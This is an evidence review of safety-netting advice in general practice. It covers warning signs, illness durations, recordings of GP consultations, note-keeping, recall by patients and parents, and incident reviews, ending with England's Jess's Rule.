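Two of the three early signs are also common in minor illnesses. The rash is more specific but appears when much of the benefit of treatment may have gone. Leg pain is both early and fairly specific, so it should be included in the advice for a feverish child old enough to complain of it. The timings are approximate because parents reported them months afterwards.

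A vague instruction about time can be dangerous when a child might have meningococcal disease. "See how he is tomorrow" may be too late, so the parent needs to check the child again that evening and during the night. The disease is extremely unlikely once an illness has lasted more than 48 hours, so worry about it can end then.

Head injury has a similar timetable. Bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering usually causes symptoms within a few hours, but they can appear 24 hours after the blow, so some hospital leaflets advise watching the patient for that long. "Watch him closely until this time tomorrow" is better than "keep an eye on him" because the family knows when the most dangerous period is over.

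### Turning a duration into a deadline

For milder illnesses, the question is how long symptoms can last before they become a concern. *Post-consultation acute respiratory tract infection recovery* combined data on 8,607 patients from 11 studies and counted the days from the consultation until the symptoms had gone.

| Main complaint | Half had recovered after | 90% had recovered after |
|---|---|---|
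| Sore throat | 4 days | 11 days |
| Middle-ear infection | 4 days | 10 days |
| Cough | 15 days | 28 days |

Suppose 100 people see a GP about a sore throat on 1 March. About 50 will still have it after four days, about 25 after a week, and about 10 on 12 March. If the GP used the average duration of four days as the deadline for returning, about half of the people who are recovering normally would be told to come back. A more sensible deadline is the point at which 90% have recovered, which the GP can give as a date, in this case 12 March.

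Twenty-eight days is probably too low an estimate of the time by which 90% of patients with a cough had recovered, because a quarter of them took 28 days or more. Follow-up probably ended at 28 days, which would explain the low estimate.

Sources disagree about how long a cold lasts. According to *Mapping the evidence about the natural history of acute infections*, reviews of untreated patients in drug trials put the mean length at between 3 and 10 days, while a 2013 review led by Thompson put it at between 7 and 15. *Efficacy and Safety of Ergoferon in Children*, a drug trial that discusses Thompson's review, adds that Thompson's estimate was considerably longer than the durations given to parents in British and American guidance. A parent who expects a cold to end within a week may mistake an ordinary cold that lasts longer for a sign of serious illness.

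A deadline based on these figures controls only the number of false alarms. The GP can't tell from it how many serious illnesses will still be causing symptoms on that date, or how much harm they will have done by then. A deadline of 11 days may suit a disease that develops over months, but it is too late for one that can kill in a day, so the advice needs to include warning signs of fast illnesses as well as a date for slow ones.

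### The wrong sign: vomiting in gastroenteritis

One common mistake is to name a symptom of the expected illness as the warning sign. A GP who diagnoses gastroenteritis and says "come back if he keeps vomiting" has named an expected symptom rather than a sign of dehydration, which is the danger.

Vomiting does little to distinguish serious infection from harmless illness. In four studies covered by Thompson and colleagues, its positive likelihood ratio ranged from 0.83 to 1.60, so vomiting was at most 1.6 times as common in children with serious infections as in those without. A mother told to return if her child is vomiting will bring back a child who is vomiting but drinking well, and may stay at home with one who has stopped vomiting but is dehydrated.

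Signs of dehydration are more useful. A study in an American emergency department included 186 children under five who had vomiting, diarrhoea or a poor fluid intake, and a third of them were dehydrated. The likelihood ratios imply that parents or staff noted reduced urine in about 86% of the dehydrated children, but also in 47% of the others. Reduced urine is therefore a weak warning sign, though a child who is passing urine normally is much less likely to be dehydrated. A dry mouth was present in 80% of the dehydrated children and 22% of the others.

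The best rule required any two of four signs: no tears, a dry mouth, an ill appearance and poor circulation in the skin. It identified 79% of the dehydrated children and wrongly flagged only 13% of the rest. A parent can check the first two signs, so "if he cries without tears and his mouth is dry" would be a reasonable conditional warning, although nobody in this study tested it at home.

The advice can still include vomiting with a deadline, such as Thursday in the GP's longer speech to the mother. This is because vomiting that lasts longer than usual suggests that the diagnosis may be wrong.

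### What a parent sees over two days

Most of these figures describe what a clinician found at one visit. A parent at home checks repeatedly, which changes both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a well child has a 6% chance of seeming drowsy at any one moment. If each check were independent, ten checks would find drowsiness at least once in 46% of well children. Real observations are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 6%. Repeated checking therefore lowers specificity, but it also raises sensitivity by catching signs that develop later. The single-visit studies cannot show which effect is larger.

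Parents and doctors also notice different things. *Who spots the spots?* describes 126 cases of meningococcal disease in children. Parents or relatives were the first to see the rash in 92 of them, and doctors in 13. Only 14 parents had noticed neck stiffness, but 57 children had it on admission. Some children may have developed it on the way to hospital, but parents may also not know how to test for it.

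Using hospital admission as the outcome causes another problem. A GP who sees a child with blue lips sends the child to hospital, so a study that counts admissions partly measures how GPs respond to the sign. In the 2022 study by Clark and colleagues, 41% of the admitted children entered hospital on the day of the consultation. Safety-netting advice is for the others, whom the GP sent home and who got worse later. To measure how well a warning sign works for them, researchers would have to ask parents to record signs at home, both in children who recover and in those who do not. The meningococcal researchers traced symptoms hour by hour, but only in children who had the disease.

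## What clinicians say and write down: recordings, records and role-play

Asking doctors how they give safety-netting advice is not a reliable way to find out whether patients receive it. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 clinicians in south-west England, and eight said they gave written safety-netting advice in at least half of their consultations. The researchers then listened to 96 telephone consultations by 20 of the clinicians, and the patient received written advice in only four. Recordings of face-to-face visits also contain hardly any written advice, though doctors might be expected to hand out more leaflets in person.

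### What GPs said in 318 recorded consultations

In 2014 and 2015, 23 GPs at 12 practices in the west of England let researchers record their routine consultations with adults, nearly all on video. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, coded the safety-netting advice in 318 of these consultations. The GPs knew they were being recorded, but not that anyone would study their safety-netting.

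The coding rules, from *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, separate advice from planned follow-up. Telling a patient to use the same cream if the rash came back counted as neither, because the patient would not be seeking medical help.

One researcher did all the coding, apart from a reliability test. In the test, coders always agreed on whether a consultation contained safety-netting advice. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the GP gave advice for a particular problem, and 88% of the time on details such as whether the advice was specific. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 for problems and 0.66 for details. The figures for how often GPs gave advice are therefore more reliable than those for what kind they gave.

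The table sets these results beside those from the telephone consultations, which the 2026 study coded with nearly the same tool.

| | Face to face, 2014–15 | Telephone, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with advice | 64.5% of 318 | 60.4% of 96 |
| Problems with advice | 46.3% of 555 | 43.4% of 166 |
| Pieces of advice with something specific in them | 47.2% of 390 | 64.5% of 93 |
| Pieces of advice with no timescale | 77.7% | 64.5% |
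| Pieces of advice that the patient resisted or questioned | 9.5% | 25.8% |
| Problems with advice where the notes mention it | 45.0% of 242 | 58.2% of 67 |

The share of problems with advice is lower than the share of consultations with advice because nearly half of the patients brought more than one problem. Even the lower figure overstates how often GPs gave advice about a specific problem, because the researchers counted "any problems let me know" at the end of a visit as advice for every problem discussed.

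A clinician who gives no safety-netting advice has not necessarily made a mistake. Of the 298 problems discussed face to face without such advice, 211 had planned follow-up, which leaves 87 (16% of all problems) with neither. Urinary problems were the least likely to come with advice (19%), but about 90% of them had follow-up. Patients with long-standing problems may also have heard the advice at an earlier visit. The recordings can't show how many of the 87 needed a warning, or whether patients who received one came to less harm.

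Individual GPs gave safety-netting advice for between 18% and 90% of the problems they saw. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each GP contributed only about 24 problems. But GPs under 50 were more likely to give advice than older ones, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients and their problems.

GPs most often warned patients about symptoms that persist, doing so for 106 problems. But they rarely gave a timescale, and they told patients the expected length of the illness for only 23% of problems. The vague advice to the mother of the vomiting boy is therefore similar to what patients usually hear. GPs conveyed uncertainty more often, for 46% of problems.

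The coding tool counts a warning as specific if the GP names a symptom, even if it is the wrong one to watch for.

The telephone patients were older and came from different practices, so the table is poor evidence of change over time. But GPs on the telephone gave a timeframe in 17 of the 23 consultations where they warned about persistent symptoms, so it is evidently possible to give deadlines in ordinary practice.

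### Vague advice at the door

In the face-to-face recordings, GPs gave about half of their advice while planning treatment and a third while closing the consultation. During treatment planning, 56% of the advice was specific, compared with 27% at the close.

Conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns in talk, suggests why. Beck Nielsen (2018), in *If you don't get better, you may come back here*, examined 52 recorded consultations in Danish general practice. People often end a conversation by making arrangements, and doctors can do the same by offering a return visit if the patient doesn't improve, without specifying a symptom or a date.

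GPs might be more specific if they gave the advice earlier, but the figures don't prove it, because a GP who has a particular danger in mind may mention it sooner.

Most patients answered with "yeah" or "OK", which doesn't show that they understood. They asked questions about the advice for only about one problem in ten. A few objected. When one GP said "Any problems, then you know where we are", the patient replied "Don't say things like that". Resistance was more common on the telephone, where one patient responded to an offer of further help by saying they would try to sort it out alone.

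GPs also gave safety-netting advice more often for the first or only problem in a consultation (57%) than for later ones (32%). *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* (Edwards, Bennett-Britton and colleagues, 2021) re-examined 295 of the same consultations, 139 of which covered several problems. In those 139, GPs gave advice for 50% of first problems, 37% of second, 28% of third and 23% of any after that. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for whether a problem was new or acute, so a patient who leaves the most worrying symptom until last is less likely to hear what to watch for. The researchers suspect time pressure, and cite research in which each extra problem lengthened a consultation by only two minutes.

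### Respiratory infections in Antwerp

Many problems seen in routine visits need no warning, so acute infections are a harder test of whether GPs give one. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* (Colliers, Philips and colleagues, 2022) analysed videos of 77 weekend consultations by 19 GPs in Antwerp. The GPs gave no safety-netting advice in 18 consultations, limited advice in 33 and fuller advice in 26. They seldom discussed uncertainty.

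Some of the advice was excellent. One GP told a man with a sore throat to go straight to hospital if he could no longer fit two fingers between his teeth, because that would mean an abscess. He could check this quickly at home. But another GP told a baby's father that children are often really ill for a week, and the father replied that his baby had already been ill for two weeks.

GPs gave fuller advice in 10 of the 14 consultations where they prescribed an antibiotic (including prescriptions to use only if the patient didn't improve) and in 16 of the 63 where they didn't. Colliers and colleagues had hoped that safety-netting would help GPs withhold antibiotics safely, so this is the opposite of the pattern they wanted. The comparison is rough because it includes only 14 prescriptions. GPs may also have prescribed for the patients who worried them most, but patients sent home without treatment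 need to know when to come back too.

### Why the notes disagree with the recordings

In the 295 consultations with both a recording and notes, GPs gave spoken safety-netting advice for 242 problems. Edwards and colleagues found some record of it in the notes for 99 of these (40.9%). An earlier count from the same archive was 45.0%. The recount was lower because researchers read the notes without considering what the GP had said, so some entries no longer qualified. For example, one GP told a patient to stop taking naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug, and come straight in if they had indigestion pains, coughed up blood or passed black stools, but wrote "discussed possible S/Es" (side effects) in the notes.

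The notes also make the advice look vaguer than it was. The advice included something specific for 56% of the problems with spoken advice, but for only 23% of those with written advice. GPs named an average of 2.2 symptoms or conditions per problem aloud and 1.4 in writing. They left 12% of the problems out of the notes. For six problems, though, the notes contained advice that nobody could hear on the recording.

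Doctors write notes to inform the next clinician and to defend themselves if something goes wrong. Of the 28 clinicians in the 2026 survey, 15 said patient care and legal protection were equally important reasons for safety-netting. A doctor worried about a complaint has more reason to record that they gave advice than to write out what the patient heard.

Records of out-of-hours care mention safety-netting much more often. Edwards, Finnikin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care*, sampled 2,400 adult consultations at a Birmingham provider between July 2013 and February 2020, and analysed 1,886 after exclusions. The notes mentioned safety-netting advice in 78% of them. The figure was also about 78% in 2014 and 2015, when the daytime consultations were recorded, compared with 32% for those daytime consultations. Out-of-hours clinicians usually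 deal with one urgent problem in a patient they don't know, and their notes go to the patient's own GP. Auditors can also assess them on whether they document safety-netting.

The proportion of consultations with safety-netting advice in the notes rose from 75.7% in 2014 to 81.5% in 2019, although the evidence for a rise was weaker once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of consultation. The recorded advice also became more specific. But clinicians recorded giving the patient something in writing in only 3 of the 1,472 consultations with advice. In 622, they had told the patient to seek help if symptoms persisted, but only 124 of those entries included a timeframe. Another 70 consultations had an entry such as "safety-netted", from which the next doctor can't tell what to expect. Advice was least common for mental health problems, at 51% of consultations, compared with 79% for physical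 ones.

When GPs record more safety-netting advice, patients don't necessarily hear more of it. The Antwerp GPs gave some spoken advice in 77% of consultations, about the same proportion as in the Birmingham notes, but recorded details of it in only 10 of the 69 available sets of notes. An auditor who read only the Antwerp notes would conclude that the GPs rarely gave advice.

Even within Birmingham, clinicians noted safety-netting advice in 85% of visits to a treatment centre but 69% of telephone consultations. The provider recorded its calls, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that clinicians wrote more after face-to-face visits because they would have no recording as evidence of what they had said. If so, differences in note-taking explain part of that gap and could also explain the rise over the years.

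### Thirty-six doctors, the same three patients

Recordings can't show whether two doctors would advise the same patient differently, because no two patients are the same. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) avoided this problem in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* by using invented cases. Thirty-six doctors from five English hospitals read each case and told an interviewer what they would say to a typical patient. Some feared that admitting doubt would cause needless anxiety.

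| Case | Doctors who gave safety-netting advice | Doctors who also said the diagnosis could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of abdominal pain and diarrhoea, normal tests, probably irritable bowel syndrome | 17 of 36 | 1 |
| One episode of chest pain in a fit man of 45, normal tests | 32 of 36 | 12 |
| Severe headache in a man of 30, normal brain scan | 29 of 36 | 1 |

In 68 of the 78 instances of advice, the doctor named at least one specific symptom, far more often than the GPs in the recordings did. But only one doctor gave a fixed time, telling the man with the headache that it should go within a day or two and to see his GP if it didn't. These doctors had no patients waiting and were probably giving the best advice they could, so lack of time can't be the whole reason doctors leave out deadlines.

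Doctors also recommended different actions. One suggested that the man with chest pain "pop to your GP if you are concerned", while others told him to call an ambulance if the pain returned and lasted. If his next episode were a heart attack, the milder advice could delay urgent treatment.

More than half of the doctors gave the man with bowel symptoms no advice. That is easier to defend, since his risk of cancer was very small after so many normal tests. But they could easily have mentioned blood in the stool.

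The doctor said openly that the diagnosis could be wrong in only 14 of the 78 instances (18%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46% of problems for which GPs conveyed uncertainty, because Cox and colleagues counted only doubts voiced as part of the safety-netting, while the GP study counted them anywhere in the consultation.

Some doctors thought it was enough to hint at a serious cause. One had told the man with chest pain to seek help if it came back, and felt that this "kind of implied" possible angina. But a patient who has just heard that the pain is probably indigestion could easily assume that any later pain is indigestion too. Another doctor saw this danger and told the man not to put future symptoms down to indigestion. Cox and colleagues cite studies of late cancer diagnosis in which patients had trusted an earlier, harmless explanation as their symptoms got worse.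 These studies leave out everyone whose harmless explanation was correct, so they show that misplaced trust can delay a diagnosis, but not how often it does.

The doctors' fear of causing anxiety has less support than they assumed. In interviews that Cox and colleagues cite, some patients found vague advice dismissive, and some worried because they didn't understand the doctor's plan. Vague advice can therefore cause anxiety too, although nobody has measured whether it causes more than the word "cancer" would.

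Doctors also feared unnecessary visits and tests, but Cox and colleagues found little evidence to support this fear. The risk probably depends on what else doctors say when they admit doubt. If the doctor says only "It could still be your heart", the man might come back with every twinge, unless he is also told to call an ambulance for chest pain that lasts more than ten minutes and comes with sweating.

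A few doctors wanted patients to worry. One admitted telling patients who seemed unlikely to return that there was something serious to rule out. This may work, but a doctor who exaggerates the danger will find it harder to convince the same patient next time. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good evidence on whether discussing uncertainty openly makes patients more likely to return when they should.

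### Software for patients who do not come back

Some GP practices use software to identify patients who do not follow safety-netting advice. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* (Black, Bhuiya and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that work within the electronic patient record or alongside it. They can alert the GP when a patient has not returned within an expected time or has missed an urgent referral, and some can text reminders to patients. None of the prominent tools could identify a patient who kept coming back with the same problem.

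These tools are better suited to planned follow-up than to conditional advice. A missed appointment is a clear event, but most people told to return "if it gets worse" stay away because they have recovered. In the invented example of a thousand patients, if only half of those with the sign return, 943 people stay away and 12 of them are seriously ill. An alert for each of the 943 would overwhelm the practice. Texting them to ask whether the sign has appeared might find some of the 12 with much less work. An alert also needs a date, and in the face-to-face recordings GPs gave a fixed time in only a sixth of the advice.

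There is little evidence that the software helps. Black and colleagues found two evaluations of C the Signs, a British tool that supports decisions about possible cancer. One reported higher cancer detection in areas that had adopted the tool than in those that had not, but areas that adopt new software may differ in other ways. In an independent evaluation in 2021, the consultancy Frontier Economics found limited evidence of better detection and no clear change in referrals. Black and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nobody had evaluated these tools with a robust design.

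Fleming, Nicholson and colleagues (2020) had already planned a study with a stronger design in *CASNET2*, a randomised trial of a cancer safety-netting toolkit built into one of England's main record systems. In this stepped-wedge trial, practices start using the toolkit at different times, so those still waiting serve as a comparison.

Staff and patients want different things from such software. In *Electronic safety-netting tool features considered important by UK general practice staff*, staff prioritised tools that are quick and flexible, support decisions and allow audits. They considered it unimportant to use the tool for every patient, or to receive an alert when somebody consults repeatedly within a short time. A patient group wanted both. The staff's reluctance is understandable because every extra alert takes up a GP's time, but an alert for repeated visits would work even if the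 GP hadn't set a deadline. It would also pick up patients who came back as advised and were sent home again.

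## What patients understand and do, and what incident reviews show

Even good advice works only if the patient remembers it, recognises the warning sign, takes it seriously and feels entitled to come back. Recordings of consultations can't show whether this happens after the patient leaves, so researchers have asked patients directly or examined cases that ended badly.

### From advice to a return visit

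Friedemann Smith and colleagues carried out a realist review to explain what has to happen between a patient hearing the advice and returning at the right time. A realist review asks why something works, for whom and in what circumstances, not how large its effect is. They searched 95 documents for explanations with three parts: a situation, the change it causes in the patient, and the result. For example, a patient with a lingering cough is afraid of looking like a time-waster. If the doctor has told her to come back even if her symptoms are the same, she feels that returning is legitimate, so she returns.

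The reviewers combined more than 20 of these explanations into a single theory, discussed it with six primary care professionals and five patient volunteers, and drew 15 recommendations from it. The table shows the main links and how credible the reviewers rated each explanation.

| What the clinician does | What should change for the patient | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the plan and any uncertainty | Understands the reasons and is not falsely reassured | High |
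| Says what is normal, when to worry and how to manage at home | Feels more in control and able to judge | High |
| Provides something to consult later | Does not have to rely on memory | High |
| Invites the patient back, even with the same symptoms | Feels entitled to return | High |
| Checks that the patient has understood | Can correct a misunderstanding before leaving | Moderate |
| Acknowledges what the patient knows about their own body or child | Feels less inferior and more confident about returning | Moderate |
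| Spreads the advice through the consultation | Hears it without a rush at the end | Moderate |
| Reduces distractions and looks at the screen in a video call | Takes in more of the information | Too weak for a recommendation |

A high rating means that the explanation is plausible and supported by other documents, but not that an experiment has confirmed it. Of the 64 research articles in the review, 36 were qualitative studies and only two were randomised trials. The review also included 13 opinion pieces. A GP can use the theory as a list of things that might go wrong, but it doesn't show which of them matters most.

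The reviewers also found nothing on how to advise patients who bring several problems, although GPs leave out more advice with each further problem in a consultation. Researchers had explored ethnicity less than any other patient characteristic.

Showing people a warning sign works better than describing it. Parents understood more clearly what to look for when somebody demonstrated the tumbler test, in which they press a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. This matters because a rash that does not fade is one of the few strong red flags that a parent can check.

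### What patients and parents want to hear

*Safety netting advice for acutely ill children presenting to ambulatory care* (Burvenich, Heytens and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups in which 30 Belgian parents discussed the advice. One parent did not know what it meant to "keep an eye on things" and would have liked the doctor to say that a fever can last four or five days. Another wanted to know how long an illness normally lasts, to have "a point of reference". GPs leave out these details more often than any others.

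The parents also asked for signs that a child is doing well, which doctors' lists of red flags don't include. A parent who knows only the danger signs has no clear way to tell that the illness is passing. If several outcomes were likely, parents wanted to hear about all of them.

When the moderator asked about the advice "If it does not improve by then, then come back", one parent said that it would be enough for them but not for their partner. The group also thought that doctors should notice when two parents disagree about how ill the child is.

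In *Parental and physician's point-of-view towards antibiotic prescriptions and discharge conversations*, a study in a paediatric emergency department, 80% of parents wanted to hear specific symptoms and instructions for returning. Doctors discussed safety-netting in 60 of 70 discharge conversations, but most parents still wanted more detail about what to watch for. Doctors gave the advice more often when they did not prescribe an antibiotic (49 of 54 conversations) than when they did (11 of 16). In the Antwerp study, doctors gave fuller advice when they prescribed, so the link may vary by place. Both studies included very few prescriptions.

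A warning that names a specific symptom may still be too vague. *Parents' Motivations for Calling an Out-of-Hours Helpline* describes parents who knew to watch a child's breathing, behaviour, temperature and fluid intake, but couldn't say what range was acceptable. "Fast breathing" didn't help them much because they didn't know how fast was too fast. Some still feared the worst even when a GP had seen the child only hours earlier and they accepted that a serious illness was very unlikely.

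Patients can also take safety-netting as a brush-off. Friedemann Smith and colleagues, citing the British qualitative study *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* (Black, van Os and colleagues, 2022), report that patients did not recognise safety-netting as a normal part of a consultation, did not always understand what the clinician was trying to tell them, and could feel dismissed. A GP may mean "come back if it's still there in three weeks" as a diagnostic plan, but the patient may think the cough isn't worth investigating. The GP could avoid this by explaining that waiting three weeks helps to show whether the cough needs investigation.

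Patients who feel dismissed find it harder to return. Burvenich and colleagues cite British research in which parents held back from seeking help because they felt professionals had criticised them before. The Swedish patients interviewed by Fernholm and colleagues said they depended on the doctor, forgot their questions during the consultation and read meaning into silence, which one said "is always the worst".

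Most of these people were unusually interested in the subject. The Swedish patients came through a patient network and a cancer organisation that worked on improving care. In Belgium, 132 parents registered and 30 took part, in discussions that lasted up to two and a half hours. They probably wanted more information than the average parent. Even so, the Belgian parents considered advice unnecessary for a common cold and most useful for first-time parents, and some saw less need for it because they could easily see a doctor.

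### What makes a parent act

*Understanding parents' decisions to seek care for children with serious bacterial infections* (van Kempen, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) is based on the accounts of 15 parents whose young children had been admitted to a hospital in The Hague with suspected serious bacterial infections. All of them had at first thought that the child had an ordinary feverish illness. They sought help when something made the illness seem abnormal.

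Some parents sought help after a single alarming change. One could hardly wake a child after an afternoon nap, and another picked up a daughter who was cold and pale, with blue lips. Others acted on a combination of symptoms. One mother did not worry about fever or breathlessness alone, since her daughter often had each, but rang the GP when they came together. Parents also sought help when an illness lasted too long, particularly if the child had a fever or a respiratory problem.

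Experience helped parents recognise warning signs. A mother whose daughter had once had meningitis noticed the same pallor, vomiting and chills and went back quickly. She also recognised a rash as a possible sign of sepsis because she worked in microbiology. Five of the 15 parents worked in healthcare, so the group probably knew more than most. A parent who has never seen a child struggle for breath may need a video or a demonstration to learn what the words mean.

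Some parents delayed seeking help because of work. Not having a GP of their own led some to seek help late and others to seek it early. Better advice would not have removed either problem.

These interviews show why parents of seriously ill children sought care, but not how well their reasons distinguish serious from minor illness. Parents of children with minor illnesses also notice pale skin. The parents already knew the diagnosis when van Kempen and colleagues interviewed them, which would have made some early signs seem more obvious than they had at home.

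### How much patients remember

In a study of telephone consultations, Edwards and colleagues asked patients whether the clinician had told them what to do if the problem got worse or did not improve. They compared 90 answers with recordings of the consultations.

| Patient's answer | Advice on the recording (55 patients) | No advice on the recording (35 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38 | 13 |
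| No | 8 | 10 |
| Unsure | 3 | 4 |
| Did not apply | 6 | 8 |

About 69% of the patients who had received safety-netting advice said they had, but so did 37% of those who had received none. Some of the second group may have been thinking of planned follow-up, an earlier consultation or what doctors usually say. The 69% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of recall. If patients who forgot the advice answered "yes" as often as those who never received any, only about half of those who received it truly remembered it, though this estimate is rough because the numbers are small.

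Patients also remember getting advice more easily than they remember what it was. The questionnaire did not test whether they could name the warning sign, the deadline or the place to call, so a patient could answer "yes" without knowing when to worry.

Patients are more likely to forget advice when they are given more of it. Selic, Svab and colleagues (2011), in *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, tested 250 patients at a Slovenian practice, on average about seven weeks after the consultation. Patients given three or four pieces of advice recalled them much less well than those given fewer. The odds of poor recall were 26 times as high with three and 57 times as high with four, but these estimates were very uncertain (the range for four was about 6 to 546 times). More educated patients remembered better. The study covered all kinds of advice, and seven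 weeks is much longer than a parent usually has to remember what to do about a fever, so the direction of the result is more useful here than its size.

This is a problem for the GP's longer speech to the mother of the vomiting boy. It contains far more than four things to remember, and she hears it while looking after a sick child, which is when the Belgian parents said they found it hardest to take information in. A shorter speech would be easier to remember but would leave out signs that matter. The GP can instead say the most urgent part aloud and send the rest in writing.

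Black has asked whether it is time to stop relying on verbal advice, because consultations are short and both patients and clinicians forget. The evidence supports adding written advice more than it supports replacing verbal advice. A systematic review led by Neill found that parents retained more about managing childhood illness when they received both spoken and written information than when they received written information alone. In conversation, a clinician can also answer questions and notice when a parent looks confused. A leaflet is still useful because parents can reread it later, including at night, and share it with a parent who wasn't at the appointment.

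Doctors can also check patients' understanding during the consultation. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, Swedish patients, carers and clinicians designed strategies that included a "teach-back" question, which asks patients to explain the plan in their own words. A GP might ask the mother, "What would make you ring us tonight?" If she says "if he's sick again", the GP has found a misunderstanding that asking "Is that all clear?" would have missed.

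### Telling patients about uncertainty

Doctors who keep quiet about uncertainty often fear that admitting it will cause worry or damage trust. Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, found 16 relevant studies, with mixed results. None clearly defined diagnostic uncertainty, so the studies may disagree partly because they measured different things.

The strongest support for the doctors' fear came from a British survey by Ogden and colleagues, which asked GPs and patients how 14 ways of showing uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence. Respondents thought looking something up in a book or on a computer would be harmless or even helpful. They expected spoken expressions such as "Let's see what happens" to be much more damaging, and patients rated these worse than GPs expected. But the respondents were predicting a reaction to a phrase, not responding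 to a doctor who went on to explain a plan.

An American study by Epstein and colleagues suggests otherwise. Actors posing as patients visited doctors, said they were worried about "something serious" and secretly recorded the conversation. Doctors rarely answered "I don't know", but patients rated those who did no lower than the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings came from real patients in the doctors' waiting rooms, who had not heard those conversations.

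Parents preferred hearing a likely diagnosis and its alternatives to hearing a bare admission of uncertainty, which suggests a way to reconcile these results. "I don't know what this is" leaves a parent with nothing to do. A doctor who says "It's probably gastroenteritis, but early appendicitis can look similar, so I'd want to see him if the pain settles low on the right" expresses just as much doubt, but also tells the parent what the possibilities are and what to watch for. In a third study, actors presented ambiguous symptoms to 23 American doctors, nearly all of whom either denied the ambiguity or admitted it and gave an instruction. Doctors may therefore rarely make the bare admission that patients dislike.

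Preference is a poor guide to safety, though, because parents might also like a doctor who sounds certain and is wrong. It would be more useful to know whether parents who hear the alternatives come back sooner when one of them turns out to be true, but Cox and colleagues found no study that answers this.

Saying nothing can cause worry too. Cox and colleagues include interviews with 20 young Norwegian cancer survivors. One had gone home from tests without knowing what the doctors suspected, then searched for the symptoms online, and found this much worse than hearing the suspicion would have been. Such accounts come only from people who did have cancer, and someone with a harmless illness might have preferred never to hear cancer mentioned.

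### When the advice failed

Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, examined 95 incidents in British remote care, nearly all involving telephone calls. They took 69 from complaints, 16 from negligence claims and 10 from other reports. Safety-netting was inadequate in many of the incidents, but it was rarely the only thing that went wrong.

In one case, a 40-year-old woman rang her GP six weeks after a caesarean section. She was short of breath and had a fast heartbeat and a dry cough. She was told to get a COVID test and to ring 111, the health service's urgent-care line, if she developed a productive cough, a fever or pain. She collapsed and died the next day from a large blood clot in the lung.

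This advice followed the form of good safety-netting because it named signs she could check and a number to ring. But a productive cough and a fever suggest a chest infection, and the advice didn't mention worsening breathlessness. The larger mistake was sending her away to wait. Her symptoms so soon after an operation were already a reason to examine her, and better wording would not have been a safe substitute for that. Her practice later concluded that an examination might have led someone to suspect the clot.

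In another case, a doctor rang about a 16-year-old girl who had been ill for five days with fever, shaking and lethargy. The doctor spoke to her older sister, said it was probably glandular fever and advised rest. The parents called an ambulance when they came home, but the girl died of sepsis. Nobody had asked why she couldn't come to the phone, and her being unable to might have been a warning sign. The case also shows the risk of advising one relative when others will have to decide what to do.

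Payne and colleagues changed ages, sexes and clinical details to protect the people involved, so the exact symptoms and advice may differ from those in the real cases. The published cases illustrate how advice can fail, but they can't establish which warning sign missing from the advice would have saved someone if it had been included.

Telling patients that their symptoms have a harmless cause can delay a diagnosis, even when the wording contains no obvious mistake. Cox and colleagues describe interviews with 27 people who learned that they had cancer after going to an emergency department. GPs had often given them a harmless working diagnosis without mentioning alternatives. Some patients may then have interpreted new symptoms to fit that diagnosis. Fear of cancer or of embarrassing tests may also have given them a reason to keep believing it.

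Other patients delay because they don't trust the GP enough. Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite research on late cancer diagnoses in which patients had felt dismissed because the GP had not explained what else might cause the symptom or what to do if it continued. Telling patients when and why to return could help both this group and those who delay because they believe the symptom is harmless.

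Doctors can also become too attached to a provisional diagnosis. In several of the remote incidents, clinicians treated a telephone diagnosis as settled, and later calls reinforced it. A 65-year-old smoker with a chronic cough and breathlessness was diagnosed with chronic lung disease. She did not improve with inhalers or antibiotics, but her practice kept monitoring her by telephone until she called an ambulance. She had heart failure and died soon afterwards. Neighbour meant the question "How will I know if I am wrong?" for the doctor, and in this case her clinicians should have taken the failed treatments as a sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

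### Why incident reports give no rates

Incident reports can show how advice fails, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many patients received a certain kind of advice and how many of them came to harm. Complaints and claims cover only some of the harmed patients and leave out patients who weren't harmed.

Incident reports alone cannot show whether vague advice is more dangerous than specific advice, because they don't include similar patients who were not harmed. More than half of the pieces of advice in the face-to-face recordings contained nothing specific, so about half of incidents would involve vague advice even if it were no more dangerous.

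How cases reach the files introduces further bias. Families complain about some harms and not others, NHS England had already selected the complaints that Payne and colleagues reviewed, and cancers that take years to emerge were probably missing. Reviewers also know how each case ended, and advice that seemed reasonable at the time can look reckless to someone who knows that the patient later died.

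For the same reason, the small number of incidents doesn't prove that remote care is safe. Payne and colleagues call serious harm extremely rare, partly because a long search found fewer than 100 cases. Other research they cite also found such incidents rare, but a count of complaints and claims leaves out harmed patients who never complained.

The causes that appear in incident reports also depend on who writes them. In an Australian study that Cox and colleagues include, GPs anonymously reported 142 diagnostic incidents. Poor communication with the patient about the need for further assessment was the main factor in only five. One was a late diagnosis of appendicitis in a patient who had not understood that gastroenteritis was only a provisional diagnosis. GPs may not know what a patient misunderstood, so patients' complaints might give a higher figure. Neither source would give the rate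 in ordinary consultations.

### Jess's Rule and the third visit

A patient who follows safety-netting advice and returns may see a doctor who repeats the first diagnosis. England introduced Jess's Rule in 2025 to deal with this. Under the rule, a clinician should think again if a patient has come three times with the same problem and still has no diagnosis. The rule is named after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer at 27 after repeated contacts with her GP practice.

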